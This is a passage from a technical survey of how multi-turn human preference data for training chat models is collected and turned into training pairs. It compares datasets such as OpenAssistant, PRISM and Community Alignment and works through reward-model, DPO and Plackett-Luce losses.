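The table lists the procedures in order of publication. "Probably" marks a continuation that fits the published account without appearing in it.

| Collection | Who writes the user's messages | Siblings per turn | Source of the siblings | Form of judgement | What the conversation continues from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | The worker | 2 | One model or two | Pick one, with a strength | The picked reply |
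| Sparrow, 2022 | A model, with the rater picking among candidates | Several | Different samples or different models | Pick the best | The picked statement, on both sides |
| Llama 2, 2023 | The annotator | 2 | Two variants of the model | Forced choice, with four strengths | Probably the preferred reply |
| PRISM, opening turn, 2024 | The participant | Up to 4 | Different models from a pool of 21 | Hidden score from 1 to 100 | The top-scoring model |
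| PRISM, later turns, 2024 | The participant | 2 | Two samples from the locked-in model | Hidden score from 1 to 100 | Probably the higher-scoring sample |
| Llama 3, 2024 | The annotator | 2, sometimes with an edited third | Two different models | Choice with four strengths, then editing | Unclear: the preferred reply or its edited version |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Existing prompts | 2, at the last turn only | Two different models from a pool of 17 | Choice by three to five annotators, with reasons | Nothing, because the history is fixed |
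| Community Alignment, 2025, revised 2026 | The annotator, except for prepared openings | 4 | One model | Pick the favourite | Probably the preferred reply |

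## Where the competing replies come from

In some collections, people write the sibling replies. In others, one model answers the same message several times, or several models answer it. The source matters because a reward model can learn only about differences between the siblings. If both replies in the dinner conversation propose a mushroom lasagne, annotators cannot show a preference for another dish, however many turns they judge. Siblings can also differ in unwanted ways. If one is always longer, the comparisons will partly reflect length.

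### Replies written by people

OpenAssistant trained its reward model on volunteers' rankings of one another's replies, which it was already collecting to control quality, filter spam and select subsets of the data. Kilcher and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned to imitate the volunteers' replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The results were mixed. These are the scores for LLaMA-30B, an openly available Meta model, after imitation training alone and after reinforcement learning, with ChatGPT for comparison:

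| Benchmark | What it measures | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Average over seven standard language tests | 68.03 | 68.51 | Not given |
| Vicuna Elo | Ranking by AI judges | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | A varied set of tests | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Writing code that works | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The only large gain is 89 points on Vicuna Elo. By the usual Elo formula, the model with reinforcement learning would win about 63% of contests against the model without it. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at writing code and barely changed the other two scores. Language models judge the Vicuna Elo contests, so the gain could partly reflect a style they like.

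Kilcher and colleagues had hoped for the large, uniform gains that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. They suggest that the source of the replies explains at least part of the shortfall, because OpenAI's raters had ranked replies generated by the model it was about to train. This is plausible because two volunteers' answers may differ in effort, spelling or knowledge, whereas a language model is more likely to make mistakes in fluent prose. A reward model trained on volunteers' writing has few labelled examples of those mistakes, but during reinforcement learning it scores only model-written replies.

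The explanation is still a hypothesis. To test it, people would have to rank samples from OpenAssistant's own model, and the model would have to be trained again on those rankings. Kilcher and colleagues planned to collect such rankings but had not done so when they published. InstructGPT also had a different base model, different raters and different tests, any of which could explain some of the gap.

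Some of the replies credited to volunteers may also have come from ChatGPT. The project's guidelines prohibited pasting in its answers, and the project banned people who did so and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could not catch everything. When people ranked a pasted answer against one a volunteer had written, they were partly choosing between two styles of writing.

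OpenAssistant's guidelines did not ask a second person replying to a message to say something different from the first. *MultiTalk* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) collected replies that were meant to differ. One annotator read a conversation between two fictional characters and wrote ten possible next lines. The conversation then continued from three of them, chosen at random, and the process repeated for up to six turns. Continuing all ten lines every time would have required more than 1.1 million replies for one opening. Continuing three required at most 3,640, and the average across the 120 openings was 2,673.

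Nobody ranked these replies, so MultiTalk contains no preference data, but it does show how varied one person's replies can be. In blind comparisons, judges found the annotators' ten lines more diverse than ten from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, 65% of the time. When judges rated diversity separately on a five-point scale, the annotators scored only slightly higher, 4.06 against 3.92. The annotators also won nearly every comparison on relevance and fluency, but today's models write far better than GPT-2, so that result is of little use in deciding how to collect data now. The way the replies were written matters more here, because someone writing a tenth line knows the other nine and can avoid repeating them, while a model that produces each reply separately cannot.

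### Whether the model in training should supply the replies

Replies are *on-policy* when they come from the model being trained and *off-policy* when they come from anywhere else. The human-written replies in OpenAssistant were off-policy. Lambert advises collecting preferences on replies from the model after imitation training, just before reinforcement learning, and considers this particularly important for RLHF.

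*Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes an experiment close to the test that OpenAssistant lacked, though with AI judges and no human-written replies. The researchers trained one reward model on pairs of replies from the model they were going to train, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 chose the better reply in each pair and later judged the trained models:

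| Source of the reward model's pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| The stronger model | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The stronger model's pairs gave worse results on both measures. Adding them to the on-policy pairs raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a test that grades answers to health questions against detailed criteria. The researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model to favor surface features that an AI judge rates highly. These results support OpenAssistant's explanation, since even excellent replies made poor training data when they came from a different source.

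Other evidence is less favourable to on-policy replies. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Mistral-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, improved more with pairs from the stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with pairs it generated itself. On-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already followed instructions. A weak model may learn more from good replies that it could not yet write, at least when the pairs train it directly.

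The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports DPO experiments supporting the idea that such data help mainly where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended requests such as creative writing. If so, on-policy siblings would matter more for the explanation of division by zero than for the dinner menu.

OpenAssistant's explanation is therefore probably partly right, but none of these experiments used its volunteers' replies. Few outsiders could run the full comparison with human judges because, as Lambert notes, by 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect that data.

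### One model answering twice

When one model writes two replies to the same message, they differ only because the software picks each word partly at random. In PRISM, one model writes both replies in every turn after the opening. Kirk and colleagues found in pilot runs that some models' default temperature left too little difference between the two, so they raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for models such as Google's PaLM 2. Even at that temperature, the settings for Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's Command models limited each choice to the five most likely candidates.

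The narrowing is visible in the scores. Kirk and colleagues found that after the opening turn, the mean score rises and the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each turn shrinks. Participants typically scored opening replies around or slightly above the middle of the scale and used much of its width. They scored later replies close together near the top. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to the design, because the participant has settled on a preferred model and that model produces two similar replies.

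Part of the fall in the score range comes from having fewer replies to compare. The opening turn has up to four replies and later turns have two, and the range of four scores is usually wider than the range of two. If scores followed a bell curve and nothing else changed, going from four replies to two would shrink the average range by about 45%. The means also differ in what they include, because the opening mean counts the losing models and the later means do not. People dropping out cannot explain the change between the first and second turns, since every conversation had to have at least two turns. The later replies are still more alike than the opening ones, but by less than the fall in range suggests.

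Close siblings make each comparison less informative. Suppose a reply's score depends on one feature, such as how cautious it is, and training has to estimate the weight w that people give to that feature. If two siblings differ by Δ on it, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of preferring the more cautious one as P = σ(wΔ). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, is then:

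Information about w = P(1 − P)Δ²

With w = 1, siblings that differ by 2 give information of 0.88 × 0.12 × 4, or about 0.42, while siblings that differ by 0.5 give 0.62 × 0.38 × 0.25, or about 0.06. About seven comparisons of the closer pair would give as much information as one comparison of the wider pair. These differences are invented, but information falls quickly as siblings become more alike because the formula includes Δ². In PRISM, slider noise makes this worse, because a few points of noise matter more when two scores are close.

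But two replies from the same model share a style, so a preference between them is more likely to be about what they say. If the model writes two vegetarian lasagne recipes and only one contains chicken stock, a low score for that one is probably because of the stock. Later turns in PRISM are therefore better suited to catching specific mistakes than to learning what kind of assistant someone wants. Another advantage is that the replies are on-policy if the developer is training that model.

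### Several models answering at once

Using several models gives the competing replies more ways to differ. PRISM's 21 models varied in size, developer and training. When two models appeared in the same conversation, their scores were generally only weakly correlated, except for closely related models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, or Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. The extra variety therefore depends on which models answer together.

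The drawback is that a preference between two models' replies reflects the models' habits as well as the content. Suppose one model answers the dinner question with a numbered menu and an offer to say more, and another gives equally good advice in one block of text. If people prefer the first reply, a reward model may learn to reward numbering and closing offers, regardless of the advice.

Kirk and colleagues tried to keep length from affecting the comparison by telling every model to answer in about 50 words. Some models exceeded the limit, and the software cut their replies off. In a statistical analysis, longer replies still scored higher, as did replies that used numbered points or ended in a question mark. Line breaks and phrases such as "As an AI" lowered scores, and outright refusals lowered them further. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest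 includes differences between models that the analysis did not measure, as well as differences between people and topics.

A model's ranking also depends on the topic. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but did not do well in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A win for Zephyr may therefore reflect how it handles disputed questions more than the quality of that particular reply. Aleph Alpha's models were at a disadvantage because they were trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations.

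PRISM records which model wrote each reply, so a developer can check how serious this problem is. The developer could give one predictor only the names of the two models and give another the replies themselves. If the first did nearly as well as the second, the comparisons would mostly reflect which model people prefer, and a reward model trained on them would learn little about individual replies.

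### Twenty-one models with similar values

Adding models does not necessarily widen the range of values in the replies. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with the replies of 21 models, a newer set than PRISM's 21. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the five countries the dataset would cover. Each person answered questions about 20 of 60 everyday prompts.

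For each prompt, participants chose among four replies. The researchers had selected three of them to represent opposite ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the fourth without special instructions. The main analysis used two dimensions from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's work on the World Values Survey:

- *Secular-rational against traditional* contrasts reason and social change with religion, family ties and respect for authority.
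- *Self-expression against survival* contrasts personal autonomy and diversity with economic and physical security.

People's choices were spread widely across both dimensions in every country. The models' replies in English were almost all on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest model score on each dimension as a cut-off and found that only 41% of people fell within the area the models covered. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen this area. Random word choices can change a sentence without changing the values it expresses.

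The 41% excludes every time someone chose Llama's ordinary reply. Participants did this 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Many people were content with the usual kind of answer, at least when the alternatives were the researchers' three. Adding these choices back shifted people's scores towards self-expression, though a substantial minority in each country still preferred survival-oriented replies. The finding matters most for that minority, because an ordinary set of siblings would rarely include the replies they wanted.

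### Asking for four different replies

When a model produces four replies separately, it writes each one without seeing the others. Zhang and colleagues' solution, *negatively correlated sampling*, is to request all four at once, with the instruction that they "represent diverse values". The model then writes each reply with the earlier ones in view, much as MultiTalk's annotators did, and can avoid repeating them.

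In one of the paper's examples, a user writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four separate answers all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for four answers together, it produced one that welcomed a break, one that proposed talking through the task, one that suggested spending five minutes on the task and one that defended slowing down.

On the 60 everyday prompts, averaged across models, sets of four separate replies included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. With the single request, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

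A rough calculation shows why drawing more separate replies is a poor substitute. If each separate reply has a probability q of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four is traditional is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. This equals 15% when q is about 4%. An annotator would then need to read about 23 separate replies to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. This assumes that q is the same for every prompt and model, which it surely isn't, but no annotator could sensibly compare 23 replies at every turn.

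Community Alignment used the method at every turn. In the opening turn, the model wrote three different replies together, and the fourth was its ordinary reply, which it was told to keep short. From the second turn on, it wrote all four together. The competing replies were therefore meant to stay different throughout the conversation, unlike PRISM's. The ordinary reply may win or lose because it is shorter than the other three, which is a small version of the problem with using several models.

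### Training on each kind of sibling

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether different siblings help a model learn different preferences. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three datasets, in which the replies came from:

1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answering each prompt four separate times;
2. PRISM's original 21 models;
3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writing four different replies in one request.

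They used only PRISM's first turn, training on 5,463 prompts and keeping 608 for testing.

The researchers used a judge built on GPT-4o, rather than people, to pick the reply that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. They did this for all four ends of the two dimensions. They then adapted two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, training it to imitate the chosen replies, and following that imitation training with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The same judge compared each adapted model with the original. A win rate of 50% means that the adaptation had no effect on the target value.

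These are the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO:

| Target value | One model, separate replies | PRISM's 21 models | One model, four different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, which a single model rarely expresses unprompted, but not with the other two. Asking one model for four different replies did much better than either alternative, giving the highest win rate in 31 of 32 combinations of method, value and model size. The exception was showing the smaller model ten examples of survival values, where PRISM's replies reached 49.4% and the four different replies reached 42.8%. Gains were uneven, and the larger model reached only 54.6% for secular-rational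 values with GRPO.

The DPO results are better evidence than the GRPO ones. With GRPO, some models collapsed, and several trained on PRISM's short replies ended up answering "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers penalised moving away from the original model, in most cases more heavily for the two ordinary datasets. A higher penalty also keeps the win rate closer to 50%, so it probably accounts for part of the gap. For DPO, they used the same setting in every case except the larger model trained towards self-expression.

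The same judge labelled the data and graded the results, so its mistakes matter less than they otherwise would. The experiment tested whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, and with ordinary sibling replies it mostly could not. Zhang and colleagues regard this failure as their strongest result. The success with different replies is weaker evidence, because they tested only two dimensions of value and human preferences vary in many other ways.

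The experiments also don't directly test later turns, where PRISM's sibling replies are most alike and Community Alignment's are deliberately different. The drawback of making them different is that, from the second turn on, annotators no longer see the reply the model would ordinarily have written. An annotator who would have liked that reply best has to pick one of the four alternatives, and the conversation continues from that one.

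## Turning ranked replies into training pairs

Most training methods take preference pairs, so a developer has to turn each ranking in a ranked tree or saved chat into pairs and attach the right conversation history to each pair. The code is short, but it determines how much each conversation counts in training, and careless code can make a reward model look more accurate than it is.

### From a tree to a list of pairs

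The prompt in a comparison can be a whole dialogue history, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, so each set of siblings in a tree is an ordinary comparison with a longer prompt. The conversion works like this:

1. Visit every user message that has at least two ranked assistant replies.
2. Follow the links from that message up to the opening prompt. The messages on this path, in order, are the history.
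3. Sort the replies by rank, best first.
4. For every two replies with different ranks, save the history, the better reply and the worse reply as one pair.
5. Save the tree's identifier and the turn number with the pair.
6. In training, *mask* the history, which means that the model reads it but only the two replies at the end count towards the loss.

OpenAssistant's balanced nine-message tree shows which training pairs result. Its opening question, P, is about division by zero and has two replies, A1 and A2. A1 has a follow-up, U1, with replies B1 and B2, and A2 has a follow-up, U2, with replies C1 and C2. Suppose volunteers ranked A1 above A2, B1 above B2, and C1 above C2.

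| Pair | Turn | History | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | P | A1 | A2 |
| 2 | 2 | P, A1, U1 | B1 | B2 |
| 3 | 2 | P, A2, U2 | C1 | C2 |

The history of the third pair contains A2, the reply that volunteers ranked lower. If all 10,364 finished trees in the first release had this shape, they would yield about 31,000 pairs, at three per tree.

One missing message in a tree can remove more than one training pair. Kilcher and colleagues note that when moderators delete a message, they must also delete everything below it. Deleting A2 removes the third pair along with its history, and also the first pair, since A1 no longer has a sibling.

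A live chat is a tree in which only one reply at each turn has a follow-up, so the same steps unroll it. A two-turn chat that continued from A1 would give the first two pairs but not the third. Where people only pick a favourite of four replies, as in Meta's Community Alignment data, the favourite beats each of the other three, but those three aren't ranked against each other, so Step 4 saves three of the six possible pairs.

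### The reward-model loss

The penalty for one comparison extends to a set of K sibling replies, y₁ to y_K from best to worst. With h for the history and r(h, y) for a reply's score, as before, the loss for the set is:

Loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(h, yᵢ) − r(h, yⱼ)), summed over every pair with i < j

A set of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction at the front turns the sum into an average. With two replies, the loss is the penalty for a single comparison. With four, it averages six penalties, and with nine, 36. OpenAssistant trained its reward models with this loss and an optional term that stopped the scores from growing too large.

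The averaging comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, in which people ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. According to Lambert, shuffling all the resulting pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Developers usually train reward models on the data only once to avoid overfitting, but when a prompt has nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over the shuffled pairs shows the model each reply eight times. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaged them, so that a prompt with nine replies counts no more than a prompt with four.

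Another approach avoids pairs and treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best reply from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three replies with scores r₁, r₂ and r₃, the probability of the ranking is:

P(y₁, then y₂, then y₃) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃) × e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃)

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which the early open chat models Starling 7B and 34B used. With two replies, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Plackett-Luce also suits data in which people only picked a favourite, because a developer can keep the first fraction and drop the rest.

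### The DPO loss for one turn

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Let w be the preferred reply, l the rejected one, and π(w | h) the probability that the model in training would write exactly w after the history h. Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β a positive constant that the developer sets. The loss for one pair is:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w | h) / π₀(w | h)) − log(π(l | h) / π₀(l | h))])

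Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered a reply's probability. Multiplied by β, it replaces the score r(h, y) in the reward-model loss, so the chat model serves as its own reward model.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the vegetarian lasagne by 5 and lowers that of the lamb with a side dish by 5. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31, so moving further can still reduce it substantially. With β = 0.5, the value is 5 and the loss is below 0.01, so moving further would reduce it very little. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to where it started.

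Masking the history doesn't change this loss as long as both replies share the same history. If the code also counted the history's words, they would add the same amount to both logarithms, and the subtraction would remove it. Masking matters a great deal when a model learns by imitation, because that loss has no subtraction to remove the history's contribution.

Both losses score a reply only on its own turn, unlike objectives that pass credit between turns. When a set has more than two replies, a developer can average the DPO loss over every pair in the set, as with the reward model.

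### Which pairs to take from a ranking

A ranking of five replies contains ten pairs, and a developer can use only some of them. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing pairs. Its data came from role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a character such as Harry Potter. Trained annotators ranked five candidate replies from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings from about 35,000 conversations to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model.

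The table shows the results and the total push on each reply's score. When all five scores are equal, each pair pushes the winner's score up by half a unit and the loser's down by half a unit. The totals show which replies the model starts to separate.

| Pairs used | Pairs per ranking | Pairs in the experiment | First push, from best reply to worst | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the ranking | 4 | About 140,000 | +0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5 | Did not converge reliably |
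| Best and worst, each against all others | 7 | About 220,000 | +2, 0, 0, 0, −2 | Early gain, then swings up and down |
| All pairs | 10 | About 290,000 | +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 | Steady rise over two passes, slight fall in the third |

Neighbouring replies are the hardest to tell apart, and the effects of neighbouring pairs on the middle of the ranking cancel, even though these pairs imply the full order (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Ding and colleagues attribute the failure of neighbouring pairs to weak signals from replies that are close in quality, which often left distant replies in a contradictory order. Pairing the best reply with the worst gives a strong, reliable signal but at first leaves the middle three unchanged. Only the full set of pairs reflects the whole order from the start.

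With 35,000 full rankings, the two larger methods would have produced 245,000 and 350,000 pairs. Their totals are lower, so some of the possible pairs must have been missing.

Cleaner labels helped as much as the choice of pairs. When the researchers removed uncertain comparisons by majority vote and a second check, both larger methods became steadier, and the model trained on all pairs no longer got worse with more training. Several experts then rechecked the uncertain sets, picking only the best and worst replies because even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five. Adding these results to the full set of pairs improved the model again.

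The finished reward model picked the better reply 88% of the time on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 71% for the best open model. It is unclear how much of that gap, if any, came from the choice of pairs, because the researchers had by then added more than 100,000 general preference pairs and other role-play data. The comparison also covers only one kind of conversation, in which taste matters more than facts.

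When a set has two replies, all three methods give the same one pair, so developers using OpenAssistant's data under its published settings, or the later turns of PRISM, don't need to choose between them. For larger ranked sets, using all pairs and averaging within each set is a sensible default.

### Turning PRISM's sliders into pairs

PRISM gives each reply a hidden score from 1 to 100 instead of ranking the replies. Scores can be converted to pairs by preferring the reply with the higher score, but when two scores are close, slider noise sometimes determines which is higher.

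Kirk and colleagues measured this noise using 44 cases in which one participant scored two or three identical replies to the same message, usually from closely related models. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, and in a quarter of cases the gap was 6.25 points or more. One participant who typed "hello" scored three identical greetings 97, 93 and 97. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating replies as tied unless their scores differ by more than 5 to 10 points. This is a rough guide from a small sample, and they chose it for ranking models, not for training a reward model.

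Four replies to the dinner question with scores of 74, 73, 50 and 31 give six pairs without a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the replies that scored 74 and 73 count as a tie, which leaves five pairs.

In PRISM's opening turns, a threshold of 5 makes 20% of the comparisons ties. The share is probably higher at later turns, where the scores are closer together, so a threshold would remove proportionally more data from the turns that have the least.

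Ties can also leave replies without a simple ranking. If three replies score 70, 66 and 62, the middle one ties with both of the others, yet the first beats the last. This does not harm pairwise training. Kirk and colleagues counted each tie as one win for each side. In a reward-model loss, that would pull the model's scores for the two replies together, while leaving the tie out would not affect them. Pulling them together makes sense if the participant found the replies equally good, but not if a clumsy slider hid a real preference.

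Scores of 1, 50 and 100 need extra care because they are unusually common. Kirk and colleagues explain the spike at 50 as participants not moving the slider, and the spikes at 1 and 100 as participants pushing it all the way to one end. A score of exactly 50 may therefore mean "average" or "never rated". In the dinner example, three of the five remaining pairs involve the reply that scored 50, so a developer might leave out those pairs and check whether the results change. Two replies that both scored 100 may not be equally good, since the participant could not score the better one higher.

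People also use the scale differently. Comparing two scores from the same person at the same turn removes most of this problem, but a fixed threshold brings some of it back. It would drop nearly every pair from a participant who scores everything between 60 and 70, although a five-point gap may mean a lot to that person. Dividing each person's scores by their usual spread before applying the threshold would fix this. Kirk and colleagues found that adjusting scores for each person did not change PRISM's ranking of models, but that is weak evidence about which individual pairs a threshold would remove.

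Turning scores into pairs also discards how strongly someone preferred a reply. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some of this information by adding a margin m to the loss:

Loss = −log σ(r(h, w) − r(h, l) − m)

A strong preference gets a larger margin m, so the reward model has to score the two replies further apart before the loss becomes small. A 43-point gap in PRISM could get a larger margin than a 19-point gap. Lambert reports that most developers don't use a margin. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as training grew.

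### When pairs share a conversation

Pairs unrolled from the same conversation aren't independent, because they share a topic, usually a rater, and much of their text. Suppose each conversation yields four pairs with a correlation of 0.3, a value invented for illustration. A standard formula from survey statistics then divides the number of pairs by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.9, so Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons would carry about as much information as 62,000 independent ones. Any positive correlation means that error margins calculated from the number of pairs are too narrow.

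Long conversations also influence the reward model more, because they supply more pairs. If a dataset has 80 conversations of two turns and 20 of ten turns, with one pair per turn, the 20 long conversations supply 200 of the 360 pairs, or 56%. If people who have long conversations want something different from everyone else, the reward model will favor their preferences. Weighting each pair by one over the number of pairs in its conversation corrects this, but it also reduces the weight of pairs from late turns, which are already scarce.

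PRISM has the opposite imbalance, because an opening turn with four replies gives six pairs and a later turn gives one. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 model comparisons, about five for each opening message. The 19,161 later turns can add at most one pair each, so opening turns would supply about 69% of the pairs even though they are 29% of all turns. Averaging within each sibling set reduces the opening turns' influence to 29%.

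Splitting the data into training and test sets takes the most care. If a developer assigns each pair to the test set with 10% probability, a test pair from a three-pair tree has a 99% chance of having at least one other pair from that tree in the training set. The test then partly measures how well the reward model remembers the conversation. With larger sibling sets, the answer can also leak, because a model that has learned that A beats B and B beats C should be able to predict that A beats C.

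The solution is to put each whole tree on one side of the split, which is why step 5 saves the tree's identifier. Some datasets need a coarser grouping. In Community Alignment, many conversations begin with the same prepared prompt, so conversations that share a prompt should go on the same side. PRISM has no prepared prompts, but 60 of its conversations open with some form of "Hello". To test whether a reward model works for new people, a developer should put all of a participant's conversations on the same side.

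In choose-and-continue data, the winning opening reply reappears in the histories of later turns. This repetition lets a developer link the turns of a conversation, but it also reveals the label for the opening turn. This is another reason to keep conversations whole.

The repetition can also distort imitation training. Lambert describes two ways to train on a conversation with several turns. A developer can unroll it into one example per assistant reply and train only on the final reply of each example, or keep it whole and train on every assistant reply. Either way, each reply counts once. If a developer unrolls the conversation and also trains on every assistant reply, the first reply of a four-turn chat counts four times and the last counts once. This mistake gives early replies too much weight and raises no error message.

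### Imitating only the best thread

Developers can also use the rankings to choose good examples and train the model to imitate only those. In a conversation tree, this means starting at the opening prompt and taking the top-ranked reply each time. In the nine-message tree, this gives the thread P, A1, U1, B1. Training then doesn't use the other five messages or the information about what made A2 worse than A1.

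*QLoRA* (2023) describes a well-known example. The researchers had developed a way to adapt large models with less memory by storing most of a model's numbers in four bits each, and they used it to train the Guanaco chat models from Meta's LLaMA. They kept only the top reply at each level of OpenAssistant's trees, which left 9,209 examples, slightly fewer than one per finished tree. They trained on the full thread, including the user's messages.

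Training on the user's messages was unusual, because most developers mask them so that the model learns only to answer. The researchers compared the two approaches on four other datasets with a seven-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 38.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when trained on the answers alone, and 37.5% when trained on the user's messages as well. Masking gave a small gain on all four datasets, but the researchers did not test its effect on conversation.

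Guanaco did very well for its time. GPT-4 compared its answers to 80 prompts with those of ChatGPT, and the scores below are percentages of ChatGPT's score:

| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco, 65 billion parameters | OpenAssistant's top threads | 99.3% |
| Guanaco, 33 billion | OpenAssistant's top threads | 97.8% |
| OpenAssistant's own model, 33 billion | OpenAssistant's data, with reinforcement learning | 94.9% |
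| Guanaco, 13 billion | OpenAssistant's top threads | 90.4% |
| Anthropic's preferred replies, 13 billion | 160,800 examples | 62.5% |

At 33 billion parameters, a model trained to imitate the best threads scored about three points higher than one trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the rankings. The gap is within the margins of error, and the two models differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that imitation is better. But OpenAssistant's reinforcement learning gained little over a much simpler method.

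The last row shows the limits of imitation. Anthropic's data had about 17 times as many examples as OpenAssistant's top threads, yet the 13-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 28 points lower. A preferred reply only has to be better than its sibling, and in Anthropic's data both usually came from 2022 models that were weaker than a careful human writer. A method that compares replies can still learn from two poor ones, but a model that imitates the preferred one learns to write poor replies. The researchers describe training on whole conversations, and Anthropic's files are almost certainly already unrolled, so early replies probably entered the training several times, which may have added to the problem.

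OpenAssistant tried the same approach with Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023. Kilcher and colleagues trained one version only on top-ranked threads and another on a mixture in which OpenAssistant's conversations were about a third of the examples and the rest came from other instruction datasets:

| Benchmark | Top-ranked threads only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Elo, judged by AI models | 1192 | 1053 |
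| OpenAI Evals | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The version trained on top threads had a Vicuna Elo above ChatGPT's 1110 and high enough to beat the mixture in about 69% of contests, but it did worse on the two tests of specific skills. Top threads seem to teach a style of answering that judges like, while the other datasets add abilities that volunteers' conversations rarely require.

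Neither project trained a comparison model on the same number of randomly chosen threads, so it's unclear whether top-thread training succeeded because of the rankings or because OpenAssistant's volunteers generally wrote good replies.

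## What per-turn comparisons reward

Unrolling a conversation produces pairs that look exactly like those from a final-turn design. A developer could get the pair with the lasagne and the side dish by stopping the dinner conversation at the second turn and asking someone to judge only the last reply. If the pairs are the same, judging every turn may just be a way to collect more of them.

### Why the objection is hard to answer

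The training loss supports the objection. A reward model's loss for a conversation is the sum of the losses for its pairs, and no term connects one turn with another. The sum would be the same if the pairs came from different conversations with the same text, and the same is true of DPO. The user's complaint about the lamb appears in the second pair, but only in the context both sibling replies share, so it doesn't lower the score of the lamb menu in the first pair.

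Final-turn designs can also cover early replies. A developer can stop some conversations after one turn and others after four, and have people judge the last reply each time. Li and colleagues criticize standard preference data because pairs that differ only in the last reply carry too little information about whole conversations. That criticism therefore applies equally to unrolled per-turn pairs.

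### What the links between turns add

Per-turn data contain information that separate final-turn pairs lack, though the usual losses don't use it. For example, the opening, middle and late labels come from the same conversation. Suppose people favour long replies at the first turn and short ones at the fourth. In a final-turn dataset, this could mean that tastes change during a conversation, or that people who hold long conversations prefer short replies. Per-turn labels can distinguish these explanations, because the same person judges the replies at both turns while working on the same task.

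The user's next message is also evidence about a reply that already has a preference label, as when someone picks a reply with a lamb menu and then writes that two guests are vegetarian. Conversations in a final-turn dataset also contain users' reactions to earlier replies, but nobody compared those replies with alternatives. A developer who wants to use those reactions needs a method that assigns credit to earlier turns.

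Per-turn data also link several choices to one person, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful that link is. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to chat with four versions of Llama side by side, without knowing which was which. They picked the best of the four opening replies, kept talking to all four models for at least two minutes, and then rated each conversation out of 100.

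| Version of Llama | Picked after the first reply | Rating of the whole conversation, against the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM's choices, with a learned profile for each person | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on everyone's choices pooled together | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
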